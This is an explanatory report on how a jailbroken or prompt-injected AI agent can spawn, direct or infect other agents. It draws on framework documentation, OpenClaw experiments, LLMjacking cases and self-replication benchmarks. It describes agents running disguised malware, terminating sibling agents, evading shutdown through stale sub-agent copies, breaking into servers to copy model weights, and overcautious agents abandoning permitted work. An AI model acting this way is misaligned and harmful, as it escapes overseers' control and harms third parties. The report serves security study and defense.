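# Whether a Jailbroken AI Agent Can Create or Direct Other Agents, and How Far One Compromised Conversation Can Reach

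## Background: agents, jailbreaks and the steps by which a compromise grows

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can also search the web, edit files, send email or run programs. In some products, it can start further agents to share its work. Developers train the underlying models to refuse harmful requests, but users and outsiders have found ways round that training, and some have used agents in real attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed. When an agent can start or instruct other agents, the damage from one compromised conversation may spread well beyond the agent involved.

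### How an agent works

Suppose a graduate student asks an AI assistant to review the research on coffee and sleep. The model produces a plan and then a request to search a database of papers. Software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the text the model will process next. The model then produces another step, perhaps a request to open one of the papers, and the process repeats until the review is complete. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this loop as a cycle of planning, acting and observing.

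The context is everything the model is given when it produces a step: the student's request, standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant, the history so far, files, and results from tools. The tools are the functions available to the model, such as the database search or an email account. The framework is the software that runs the loop, holds the tools and starts or stops agents. Reid and colleagues call it the harness, and give Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as examples. The model can act only by producing text that specifies an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, which the framework then carries out or blocks.

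A large review is soon too much for one agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a common solution. A lead agent, or orchestrator, plans the work, saves the plan to memory and splits the question into parts. It then spawns sub-agents, meaning it starts them through a function the framework provides. Each sub-agent receives an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. For the coffee review, one sub-agent might look for laboratory experiments while another looks for surveys. They search in parallel and send back condensed findings. If gaps remain, the orchestrator starts more sub-agents, and a final agent matches the claims in the review to their sources. In its instructions to the orchestrator, Anthropic suggests one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

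A sub-agent may run the same model as its parent, but it is a separate agent because it has its own context. Its inheritance is the context, tools and credentials (such as passwords and keys to other systems) that it receives from the parent at the start. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) distinguish three memory settings, in which the child receives all, selected parts or none of the parent's memory. The sub-agent that looks for surveys needs the student's question and the search tool but not the student's email account, which some frameworks may give it anyway.

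Reid and colleagues consulted companies about the market in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected their agents into networks. The main exception was coding tools that start worker agents.

### Three ways an agent comes to act badly

A jailbreak is input from an agent's own user that gets the model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes it as a direct prompting attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's primary user. The techniques include role-play, in which the user assigns the model a persona that conflicts with its rules, and long conversations that start innocently and escalate. In the running example, the student would talk the assistant into breaking into a publisher's servers to get papers behind a paywall.

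How hard it is to jailbreak an agent depends heavily on the model behind it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported finding jailbreaks that work across a range of harmful requests in every system it tested, although the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using its automated toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 to cover every domain tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could also be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

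In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. One of the papers on coffee might contain an invisible instruction for any AI that opens it to email the student's notes to a stranger. The attack works because, as NIST explains, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The framework can label the paper as a document, but the model still processes its words alongside the student's. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent to answer the overnight email, and the agent reads a planted message and sends the user's bank statements to the attacker.

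Prompt injection attacks have grown subtler. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email disguised as routine office business, an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 and that worked half the time in testing. Newer models resist these attacks better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the Sol version of GPT-5.6 failed more often against instructions hidden in content that agents process (3.77%) than against attacks typed into the chat (about 0.05%).

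An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic's early research agents sometimes spawned 50 sub-agents for a simple query, or kept searching the web for sources that did not exist. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents misread goals, among other failures, in a two-week experiment with autonomous agents. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that found multi-step ways around their safety limits without being prompted to. Groups of agents can also fail through miscoordination, conflict and collusion, as Hammond and colleagues warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

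All of these can look alike from outside, as when an agent sends an email it should not have sent, but they differ in who is harmed and who can step in. After a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the victims are mostly other people. A confirmation box does not protect them, because the user will click "yes". Only the company that runs the model or the product can step in, and NIST lists measures it can take, including monitoring activity, cutting off the session and banning the account.

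The user is often the victim of a prompt injection, so banning them could punish the wrong person, and the attacker may have no account to ban. A user who is the victim also has good reason to help. OpenAI advises users to give an agent only the access its task needs, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to watch the agent while it works on sensitive sites such as a bank's.

If an agent causes damage without having been attacked, both the user and the company want it to stop, but one of them has to notice the problem first. It is less clear who is responsible for the damage, and *Agents of Chaos* leaves that question to legal scholars and policymakers.

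### From harmful text to harmful actions

A jailbroken chatbot directly produces text for one reader. The text may be dangerous, for instance if it explains how to build a weapon, but somebody has to act on it before anyone else is harmed. A jailbroken agent can cause harm without that step. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) contrasts harmful text, which people can filter or ignore, with a forbidden tool call, which may have irreversible effects as soon as it executes.

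Their experiment also shows that a model's written answer is a poor guide to what it does with its tools. They gave six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance, then sent them jailbreak requests. All six sometimes refused in writing but made the forbidden tool call in the same exchange. In one case, a model cited data-protection rules in its answer while querying clinical data and exporting a document. There were still 219 such cases when the models had standing instructions to check authorisation first. Because the tools were simulated, the experiment counts attempted calls and doesn't show how many a real system would have blocked.

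*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* also found that access to tools produced safety failures in models that followed safety rules when they could only write text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models working as chatbots. Yet *ClawSafety* (2026) points out that most jailbreak research has measured harmful text. FAR.AI's prices are also for extracting harmful information, so a model that is expensive to jailbreak in chat may be cheaper to misuse as an agent.

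An agent also continues to act after producing a harmful output, with the whole history in its context at every later step, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer is over once the model has produced it. A compromised conversation is a single session whose context contains a jailbreak or injection that the agent is acting on.

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, tested whether a warning partway through such a session can stop an agent from taking an unauthorised action. They built 192 office-style tasks, each with a legitimate goal and an opportunity for unauthorised action, and paused eight agents just before they could act. Each agent then continued twice from the same point, once after a neutral reminder to review the remaining work and once after a prompt that also asked it to assess safety and permissions. Qwen3-14B took the unauthorised action both times in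 85.7% of these pairs of continuations, and Qwen3.6-27B did so in 1.0%. Half of the pairs contained the jailbreak and half a harmless substitute, so these percentages describe how much a warning helps, not the separate effect of the jailbreak. The models were also fairly small, with public weights. Still, a late warning clearly does not reliably prevent unauthorised actions, and on harmless versions of the tasks it made some agents abandon work they had permission to do.

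### Creating, directing and infecting

A compromised agent can create a new agent, direct an existing one, or infect one that belongs to someone else. Discussions of agents that "spread" often conflate these three events.

Cai and colleagues use a notation that helps to separate them. They describe a network as a set of agents *A* and a set *E* of links from parent to child. An agent *a* with the "spawn" capability may create a new agent *b*, which adds *b* to *A* and the pair (*a*, *b*) to *E*. The parent, or the framework on its behalf, also sets what *b* can do and remember. If the student has jailbroken the review assistant, creation means that the assistant starts ten new sub-agents and gives each one part of the break-in. An agent with command-line access may also be able to start another agent as an ordinary program, without using the framework's own function for creating agents.

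Directing an existing agent changes neither set. Suppose the university library already runs an agent that orders and pays for books. The compromised assistant might send it a purchase request. The ordering agent has its own instructions, its own credentials and a context that the jailbreak never entered, so the outcome depends on whether it treats the request as legitimate. Security specialists call an agent a confused deputy when it uses its permission on behalf of another agent that lacks it. Reid and colleagues observe that receiving agents tend to treat upstream requests as authorized.

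Infection means that a compromise spreads to someone else's system and keeps spreading from there. Suppose the assistant emails a draft review containing a hidden malicious instruction to a co-author at another university. The co-author's agent reads the draft, follows the instruction, and copies it into the next document it sends out. If the agent had followed the instruction without passing it on, this would be an ordinary prompt injection. In Cai and colleagues' model, every sub-agent has exactly one parent, so the agents form a tree with the main agent at its root, and the co-author's agent is in a different tree. The attack began as a jailbreak by one user, but it reaches the co-author's agent as an injection from a third party, and the co-author is now one of the victims.

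Ownership also determines who can act. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation fully controls the links between its own agents. Contracts or platform rules can govern a link to another organisation's agent, but a link to an unknown agent on the open web may not be governed at all. The student's university could shut down every sub-agent that the assistant created on its systems, but it could not act directly against the co-author's agent.

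### The argument in four premises

The worry that one jailbroken agent could do damage on a large scale rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The compromised agent can start other agents or reach existing ones.
2. Those agents inherit the compromise, or they obey the compromised agent anyway.
3. Together, the agents do more harm than one agent could do alone.
4. Nobody stops all of them in time.

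If all four hold, one conversation can cause harm far beyond itself.

The first premise concerns access, meaning which functions the framework offers, which programs the agent can run, and which addresses it can write to. The second can be met in two ways, because a sub-agent may start with the jailbreak already in its context or may start without it and follow the orchestrator's instructions. The second way can be hard to detect if the orchestrator uses decomposition, splitting a task into parts that each look harmless alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get harmful output from a model in the same way, by breaking a request into smaller steps.

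The third premise is about amplification, which compares the harm done by all the agents involved with the harm the first one does alone. Ten agents with separate email accounts might send ten times as many fraudulent messages as one. If they share an account with a daily limit, they might send no more than one would, so the extra agents would only add to the cost. Infection may add harm through access instead of volume, since each newly infected agent can open files that the first could not.

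The fourth premise is that agents act faster than people can review their actions, and that stopping the first agent may not stop the others. Reid and colleagues list the case in which an operator terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it spawned keep running unseen.

The premises must all hold in the same system and for the same agents. An experiment in which a sub-agent inherits a jailbreak is weak evidence about scale if that framework allows only three sub-agents, and an instruction that spreads through a thousand agents may do little damage if they can only write text. Evidence about the whole series of steps is harder to find than evidence about the first. Cai and colleagues note that researchers have studied at length how an attack compromises a single agent, but know less about what happens next inside a network.

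## Creating sub-agents inside an agent framework

A jailbroken agent needs no further exploit to start other agents if its framework has a function for creating them, and by 2026 many coding agents had one. In March, the programmer Willison (2026) linked to sub-agent documentation for a range of coding agents and described the pattern as widely supported. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, call delegation a default feature of Claude Code and Codex. Products differ in how many sub-agents an agent can start and in what each sub-agent inherits from the conversation that created it.

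### What current products allow

The table gives default settings from Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, from OpenAI's documentation for Codex and from OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

| Product | Sub-agents at once | Layers below the main agent | What can lead to a spawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 20 per session | 3 | Claude's own choice or the user's request |
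| Codex, September 2026 | A cap that Codex chooses if the user sets none | No depth setting listed | The user's request, a project's instruction file or a skill |
| OpenClaw, October 2026 | 5 active children per agent | 5 | The agent's own choice or the user's command |

Claude Code allows up to 20 sub-agents to run at the same time. Anthropic sets no limit on the total over a session, so Claude can start another batch when one finishes. Sub-agents at the third layer don't get the tool for creating more sub-agents, so they have to do the work themselves. Users can change both limits, and the limit of 20 does not apply in "ultracode" mode.

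Several of these defaults were stricter in the first half of 2026. According to claudefa.st's *nested subagents*, a third-party guide from June, Claude Code had just gained the ability to let sub-agents spawn others, but Anthropic's documentation still ruled it out. In May, OpenAI's *Subagents* listed a limit of six open threads and one layer of sub-agents, and Codex started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked. OpenAI warned that extra layers could turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of spawning.

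By September, Codex would also delegate if a project's instruction file or a skill (a packaged set of instructions for a type of task) called for it. Users often haven't written those files themselves, so someone who can edit a shared project's instructions may be able to make a colleague's Codex start agents.

OpenClaw's defaults changed most. In May, OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* listed a default depth of one, and sub-agents did not receive the spawning tool. By October, the default allowed spawning through five layers, the deepest setting available.

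Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can use far more sub-agents. Moonshot's *Agent Swarm* says the main agent directs up to 300 of them through as many as 4,000 steps. Moonshot trained the main agent to do this by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that succeeds in practice runs. *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, also from Moonshot, describes an agent that learns when to work in parallel, "whom to hire" and how to delegate, without people designing the organisation. The swarm is meant to make work faster, and Moonshot reports that it cuts the critical steps in a large search by a factor of 3 to 4.5. People use the swarm through Moonshot's website and app, so the company can stop it.

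A sub-agent usually gets most of its parent's tools. In Claude Code, it inherits all but a short list of them by default. Even a sub-agent that works in the background keeps the command line, file editing, web access and any outside services the user has connected. Whoever defines a type of sub-agent can limit it further, for example to read-only access. Codex passes on the parent's sandbox policy, which restricts what an agent's commands can reach. In OpenClaw, every agent can fall back on a shared pool of credentials, and no setting isolates an agent from that pool.

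Human approval applies mainly to the actions of sub-agents. When a sub-agent in Claude Code needs permission, the user sees a prompt in the main session that names the sub-agent. Codex also labels such requests with their source, and if nobody can answer, the action fails. Claude Code never counts a message from another agent as approval, so a compromised parent agent cannot approve its sub-agents' actions.

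In both products, if the user turns off permission prompts for the main conversation, the sub-agents also run without them, even where their own definitions are stricter. A user who has jailbroken the agent can therefore turn off the prompts for the main agent and all its sub-agents at once.

### What a sub-agent inherits

An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent works from a message in which Claude describes the task, and it does not see the earlier conversation. A fork starts with the parent's whole message history, standing instructions and tools, and runs on the same model. Claude can start forks on its own unless the user turns the feature off. Anthropic says a fork costs less than a fresh sub-agent when the task needs the same background, so there is an ordinary commercial reason to copy the parent's whole context.

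OpenClaw can start a sub-agent with a clean transcript or with the parent's, and it starts most with a clean one. Codex has a setting that gives a sub-agent all, some or none of the parent's turns. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that sub-agents were getting the parent's full context.

Cai and colleagues include such differences in their model of the agent tree. Each agent *a* has a memory *m*(*a*), a role that authorises certain tools and services, and a set of capabilities such as spawning, ending or messaging other agents. The main agent is *a*₀. Some sub-agents are "session-based" and hold a continuing conversation with a user or parent. "Task-oriented" sub-agents start from a prepared prompt, do one piece of work and report back.

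The model includes three invariants, which are rules that a secure framework should never break:

- Memory isolation: if child *b* should inherit everything from parent *a*, then *m*(*b*) ⊆ *m*(*a*). If it should inherit a part, then *m*(*b*) ⊆ σ(*a*, *b*), where σ(*a*, *b*) is the selection that the parent specifies. If it should inherit nothing, *m*(*b*) starts empty.
- Resource access control: Access(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*)), where ρ(*b*) is the role of *b* and τ(ρ(*b*)) is the set of tools and services that the role authorises.
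- Termination scope: an agent may end another only if it has the capability to do so and is either the other agent's parent or the main agent.

A framework breaks the memory rule if it copies the parent's whole memory into a child that needed only part of it, but the rule limits only how much is copied, regardless of content. A fork is meant to inherit everything, so a fork that carries a jailbreak into a new agent breaks none of the three rules. A framework could therefore follow all three and still spread a compromise through its own tree of agents.

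### How one instruction reaches every descendant

Suppose a malicious instruction has entered the main agent's memory, and the framework copies the parent's full memory whenever an agent spawns another. Any child the main agent then spawns has the instruction in its memory, and so does any agent that child spawns, and so on at every further layer. Cai and colleagues use the term "transitive contamination" for this spread from a single injection in the main agent to all its descendants.

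A sub-agent that was already running when the injected instruction ε arrived has an older copy of the memory, without that instruction. An injection into a sub-agent passes down to that agent's own children but does not reach its siblings by this route.

The result is also about what a memory contains, and a model may still refuse an instruction in its context. There is some reason to expect a fork to comply, because it runs the same model on the same history that led the parent to comply, with only a new task added at the end.

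Product limits determine how far the copying can go. Cai and colleagues note that sub-agents in the OpenClaw version they studied did not have the spawning tool by default, so "every descendant" meant every direct child of the main agent. Under the October default, a chain of copies could run through five layers if each agent asked for a full copy. In Claude Code, a fork cannot create another fork, so an unbroken chain of complete copies ends after one link, although the main conversation can have many forks.

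A narrow brief can keep a hidden instruction from reaching a task-oriented sub-agent. Suppose the assistant reads the coffee paper with the hidden instruction to email out the student's notes, then starts a sub-agent with the brief "find surveys of coffee drinkers published since 2015". The hidden instruction is in the parent's context but not in the brief, so the sub-agent never receives it. In the model, ε reaches a task-oriented child only if the part of memory containing it goes into the child's starting prompt. Cai and colleagues describe narrow briefs as a partial natural barrier.

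The barrier is only partial because the compromised parent often writes the sub-agent's brief. The parent can include the malicious instruction in it or describe a harmful task in harmless words. The outcome then depends on whether a sub-agent with a clean context obeys.

A fresh context can still contain malicious instructions. Claude Code loads the project's instruction files into most sub-agents, and OpenClaw adds two standing files of its own. A malicious line in one of those files would reach sub-agents that had inherited nothing from the conversation. If the sub-agent working on the coffee review opens the same poisoned paper, it also picks up the instruction directly.

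### Stale copies

Removing the malicious instruction from the parent does not remove it from a sub-agent that is already running. Cai and colleagues derive this from the fact that parent and child do not share a memory after the spawn:

1. At time *t*₀, the parent's memory contains ε, and the parent spawns a child with a copy of that memory.
2. Parent and child continue separately, and the framework does not synchronise their memories.
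3. At a later time *t*₁, someone notices ε and removes it from the parent's memory.
4. The child still has the version from *t*₀, including ε, and can continue to act on it.

While working on the coffee review, the assistant might read the poisoned paper and fork itself five times before the student notices anything odd. The student then tells the assistant to ignore the paper's instruction, and it does. But the five forks still have the conversation from before the correction, so they remain compromised.

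New restrictions may not reach a running child for the same reason. If the student tells the parent after *t*₀ not to send any email, the child does not receive that instruction. Narrowing what the child inherits does not solve this, because even a one-line brief can contain an order that the parent later withdraws. Cai and colleagues treat excessive copying and missing synchronisation as separate weaknesses that make each other worse.

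A contaminated sub-agent might also pass the instruction back to its parent, because its report goes into the parent's context. Claude Code scans these reports and flags text that imitates system messages or mentions certain permission settings. The scan does not determine whether the content is malicious, and Anthropic does not present it as a substitute for restricting what a sub-agent can reach.

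How serious stale copies are depends on how the user cleans up. In OpenClaw's October version, fully resetting a conversation cancels its unfinished sub-agents, and the reset reports a failure if it cannot cancel them all. Stopping an orchestrator also stops everything below it. Both measures handle running children much better than a correction typed into the chat, but OpenClaw keeps the children's transcripts after a reset.

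It also fixes part of a sub-agent's tool policy when the sub-agent starts. If the owner later changes which tools a particular sender may use, a running sub-agent can keep the old rule, although current global and sandbox restrictions still apply.

In Claude Code, the parent can send a running sub-agent a correction, which the sub-agent treats as normal task direction. This helps if the parent knows there is something to correct, but the old text stays in the sub-agent's context. Claude Code stores sub-agent transcripts separately from the main conversation, so compacting a long conversation to save space might remove a malicious instruction from the parent's history but does not change the sub-agents' transcripts. If Claude later resumes a finished sub-agent, the sub-agent gets its full history back. Claude cannot resume a sub-agent that the user stopped until the user resumes it.

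### Demonstrations in OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues tested the weaknesses on OpenClaw 3.13 in an isolated container, with a Discord server where users and agents could chat. They kept most default settings but turned on command-line access. They don't report the number of trials or the success rate for any attack, so the results show that these failures can happen, but not how often.

Researchers tested whether a sub-agent inherits rules from the main agent by giving the main agent a harmless standing rule to read a certain file and report its contents whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it start a sub-agent to tell jokes about history, and told the sub-agent nothing about the file. After changing the file's contents, they sent the sub-agent a phrase containing "popcorn", and it reported the new text. This showed that the sub-agent was following the inherited rule,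 because an answer repeated from the main agent's history would have contained the old text.

The joke-teller may have inherited the rule because of the kind of sub-agent it was. According to OpenClaw's documentation from May, sub-agents attached to a chat thread (supported only on Discord) started with a copy of the parent's transcript by default. Other sub-agents started without one unless the parent asked for a copy. If the tested version worked the same way, a background research sub-agent would probably not have inherited the rule. The rule was also harmless, so the experiment did not test whether a sub-agent would follow an inherited instruction that its safety training taught it to refuse.

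To test for excess access, the researchers opened a sub-agent session with an unrelated starting prompt, then told it to run a malicious program with a music file's extension. The sub-agent ran the program and set it to start whenever the user logged in. OpenClaw did not block any step or ask for confirmation. The researchers had disguised the program to get past the model vendor's safeguards, which suggests that the model might have refused a more obvious request. They had also enabled the command line themselves, although they note that people often have to grant such access to get the most out of an agent. Every sub-agent, including one created to tell jokes, receives that access once the owner grants it.

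In another demonstration, one sub-agent terminated another. The main agent started a "BTC Reporter" to give the price of Bitcoin every half hour and a "BTC Tracker" to update the price every ten seconds for an hour. The researchers then told the Reporter in plain language to terminate the Tracker, and it did so without authority from the main agent. This broke the rule on termination, because the Reporter was not the Tracker's parent. In a more serious case, a compromised sub-agent might shut down one that was checking its work.

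How the Reporter did this is less clear. Cai and colleagues attribute the termination to the agent's own reasoning rather than a specific tool call. But a model cannot end a process by reasoning alone, so the framework must have carried out some action for it, possibly through the command line. OpenClaw's May documentation limits the tool for managing sub-agents to an agent's own children. If the tested version already had this limit, the Reporter got around it.

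The demonstration of stale memory used a shared file. The main agent checked that the file contained the word "SAFE" and recorded it as verified. Meanwhile, a compromised sub-agent overwrote the file with "COMPROMISED", but the main agent's record still described it as safe. This is a hazard when agents work in parallel, but it differs from the four-step case above, in which a child keeps an instruction after someone has cleaned the parent. The four-step result is based on the derivation and on how the frameworks handle memory.

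The researchers also did not chain the weaknesses together. In the full attack they describe, a sub-agent inherits a malicious instruction, uses tools its job does not require, and terminates a sibling agent that might have detected the attack. Each step worked alone, but in the tool and termination demonstrations the researchers gave the sub-agent its instructions directly. An attacker who reached only the main agent would have to rely on the inherited instruction to make the sub-agent take those steps.

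### Other models and frameworks

Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The core failures occurred with all five, though the researchers again reported no rates. They conclude that the fault lies in the framework and that changing the model does not meaningfully improve security.

That conclusion is convincing for inheritance, because software copies the transcript before the new model session produces any output. It is weaker for the other demonstrations, because whether a sub-agent runs a suspicious file or shuts down a sibling agent on request depends partly on the model. A more cautious model might refuse even if the framework would allow it. The models used are also no longer the newest. By September, OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6 for most work in Codex.

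The framework made more difference. Hermes and Agent Zero, two other open-source frameworks, offer only task-oriented sub-agents. Each sub-agent starts from a prompt for its role instead of a full copy of the parent's memory, so contamination spreads only through what the parent selects to pass on. Neither framework has session-based sub-agents, so the attack in which one terminates a task-oriented sibling does not apply.

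A correction to the parent agent still does not reach a child agent in the middle of a task, and neither framework limits each role to a fixed list of tools. The resulting tool access is harder to exploit in Hermes than in OpenClaw, partly because Hermes checks for certain keywords and asks the user to confirm critical commands.

Cai and colleagues attribute the better results more to missing features than to deliberate security design. Sub-agents in Hermes and Agent Zero inherit little by convention, but no enforced policy would prevent new kinds of sub-agent from inheriting more. Recent changes to the larger products give this worry some support. Within a few months, OpenClaw went from one layer of sub-agents to five, and Claude Code gained both nesting and forks that Claude can start by itself. Cai and colleagues propose fixes, including a registry that checks every tool call against the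 sub-agent's role, so that the framework would enforce the limits whatever the model tries to do.

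## Starting agents outside the framework

The caps on sub-agents in Claude Code and OpenClaw do not cover agents that another agent launches from the command line as ordinary programs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of launch as part of a larger experiment, in which an agent that had broken into a test server had to start a second agent from the command line. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that anyone can download, did so in 27 of the 28 runs that reached this point, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so in 15 of 30.

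The new agent also needs a model to call. It could use a hosted model through an account or key, a model server that someone else has left open, or a downloadable model installed on a computer that the parent agent controls. In the first two cases, the parent only opens another session of a model that is already running. In the third, it has to copy the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and run them on suitable hardware. An agent based on Claude or GPT cannot copy itself this way without stealing the weights from its developer, but it can open another session or install a different company's model.

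### Another session of a hosted model

An OpenClaw agent consists of a few text files and an open-source framework that sends requests to a model. *Personality self-replicators*, a post from March 2026, argues that such an agent can replicate by copying those files, whereas even leading models would struggle to extract their own weights and run them elsewhere. If the files contain a jailbreak, the copy starts with it.

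The framework can run on an ordinary computer, but using the model costs money at every step. The copy therefore needs an API key, a code that tells the model's provider which account to bill. The parent may already have a key, since OpenClaw agents share a pool of credentials. Otherwise the parent has to steal one or open an account, which requires a means of payment and sometimes an identity check. If the copy has no income, it stops when the account runs out of money.

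The model's provider is in the best position to notice these agents, because it processes every request. The owner of a stolen key may also notice the bill. The provider can revoke the key, which stops every agent that depends on it, wherever the framework is running. *Personality self-replicators* compares such agents to computer viruses and suggests they could be similarly hard to shut down. That is plausible for copies spread over many accounts and providers, but not for a group of agents on one key.

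Someone who has jailbroken their own agent gains little except speed by having it start agents outside the framework, since they could open more sessions by hand. The method matters more after a prompt injection, because the extra agents could run on the victim's API key and at the victim's expense.

### Somebody else's model server

Some companies run models on their own servers, or run a gateway that forwards requests to a paid account with a commercial provider. If a company leaves either one open to the internet, anyone who finds it can use it to run an agent without an account, payment or identity check. Security researchers call this theft of model access LLMjacking.

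Many people are looking for such servers. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy that received more than 113,000 requests in a month. In 23% of them, the sender was trying to find out what AI the server offered or to exploit it. There were 175 active attempts to hijack the model in the final week.

Some intruders bring a ready-made agent. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent hijacking exposed AI backends to power offensive operations* describes a March 2026 case in which somebody connected a Codex agent to a gateway that the researchers had deliberately left with a default key. Another operator connected a hacking toolkit to an exposed model but had not yet given it a target. In June, the security company Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model as the "brain" of an automated hacking tool.

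The security company Symantec published a more detailed case on 21 October 2026. Its researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the operators of an attack agent sent it their entire working prompt. According to Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the operators expected a live model to carry out the instructions. The request defined about 74 tools, including tools for scanning the internet, breaking into common web software, copying databases and controlling a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. In a mode the operators called "Skynet", the model was to keep infecting machines and installing cryptocurrency-mining software.

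The prompt also contained a jailbreak for commercial models. It described stealing passwords and keys as routine development work and gave the model the role of a companion devoted to the operator.

This is strong evidence that the operators designed the agent to run on models they did not own, with no person approving its actions, and that they expected some of those models to refuse. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports Symantec's view that none of the techniques was new, but that combining them in one self-directed agent lowers the skill an attacker needs.

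Symantec's decoy did not execute the tools, so it is unknown whether a real model would have obeyed or whether any of the break-ins would have succeeded. The 100,000 steps in the instructions were a maximum, and a model on a stranger's server might have lost track of the task long before reaching it. The operators also planned to put mining software on infected machines, which would earn money without creating new agents. But the agent also searched for more exposed models, and each could in principle have powered another copy.

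The owner of a hijacked server can notice the extra cost or processor load and end the intrusion by closing off access. If a commercial provider supplies the model behind a gateway, that provider can also detect the abuse, but a ban would apply to the victim's account. If the owner hosts the model, no provider is involved. Poireault notes that attackers who use this method stay anonymous and avoid account bans.

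### Testing the skills needed for replication

An agent that installs its own model no longer depends on a provider or a careless server owner, but it has to do much more. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a benchmark that divides the work into 20 families of tasks. The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power and the money for it, installing the model, and keeping access to the machine. In one task, an agent has to pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud company.

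On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Air and colleagues cite a separate result from the RepliBench paper, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families when given ten attempts at each task.

In the third quarter of 2025, the top five models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and had more trouble installing a model and keeping access to the machine. An agent that only needs another session of a hosted model can skip those later stages, so this easier route requires the skills the models were already best at.

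RepliBench scores each skill separately, and its tasks are simpler than their real equivalents. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time, if the chances were independent and it could not retry. In December 2025, AISI considered models unlikely to replicate successfully under real conditions and had no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. That lack of evidence is less reassuring about a compromised agent, because the attacker can tell it to replicate.

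Researchers at Fudan University announced in 2024 that AI models had copied themselves. In their 2025 follow-up, Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, copied itself in 70% of attempts. Critics usually object that the researchers supplied much of what the agent needed. Air and colleagues point out that the agent already had direct access to the target machine. It did not have to break in or pay for hardware, so the result mainly showed that a fairly small model could install software.

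### Breaking in and copying a model

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the break-in. In a single prompt, they told the agent to attack a web application on a named server, find login details and install a working model there, along with the framework to run it. The agent had to discover the application's weakness itself. They counted a run as a success if the installed model answered requests.

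The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT could not copy theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The table shows results for the first server.

| Model running the attack | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
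| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The last column is the most relevant to a jailbroken agent. Refusals make a large difference for an agent with its safety training intact. GPT-5.4, for example, produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs.

The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy then reached one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it. However, they had arranged for the same server name to lead to the next target each time.

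Such chains usually failed in the larger set of tests. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, and again never refused. At a 6% success rate, a copy would need to attack about 17 similar servers, on average, to produce one successor.

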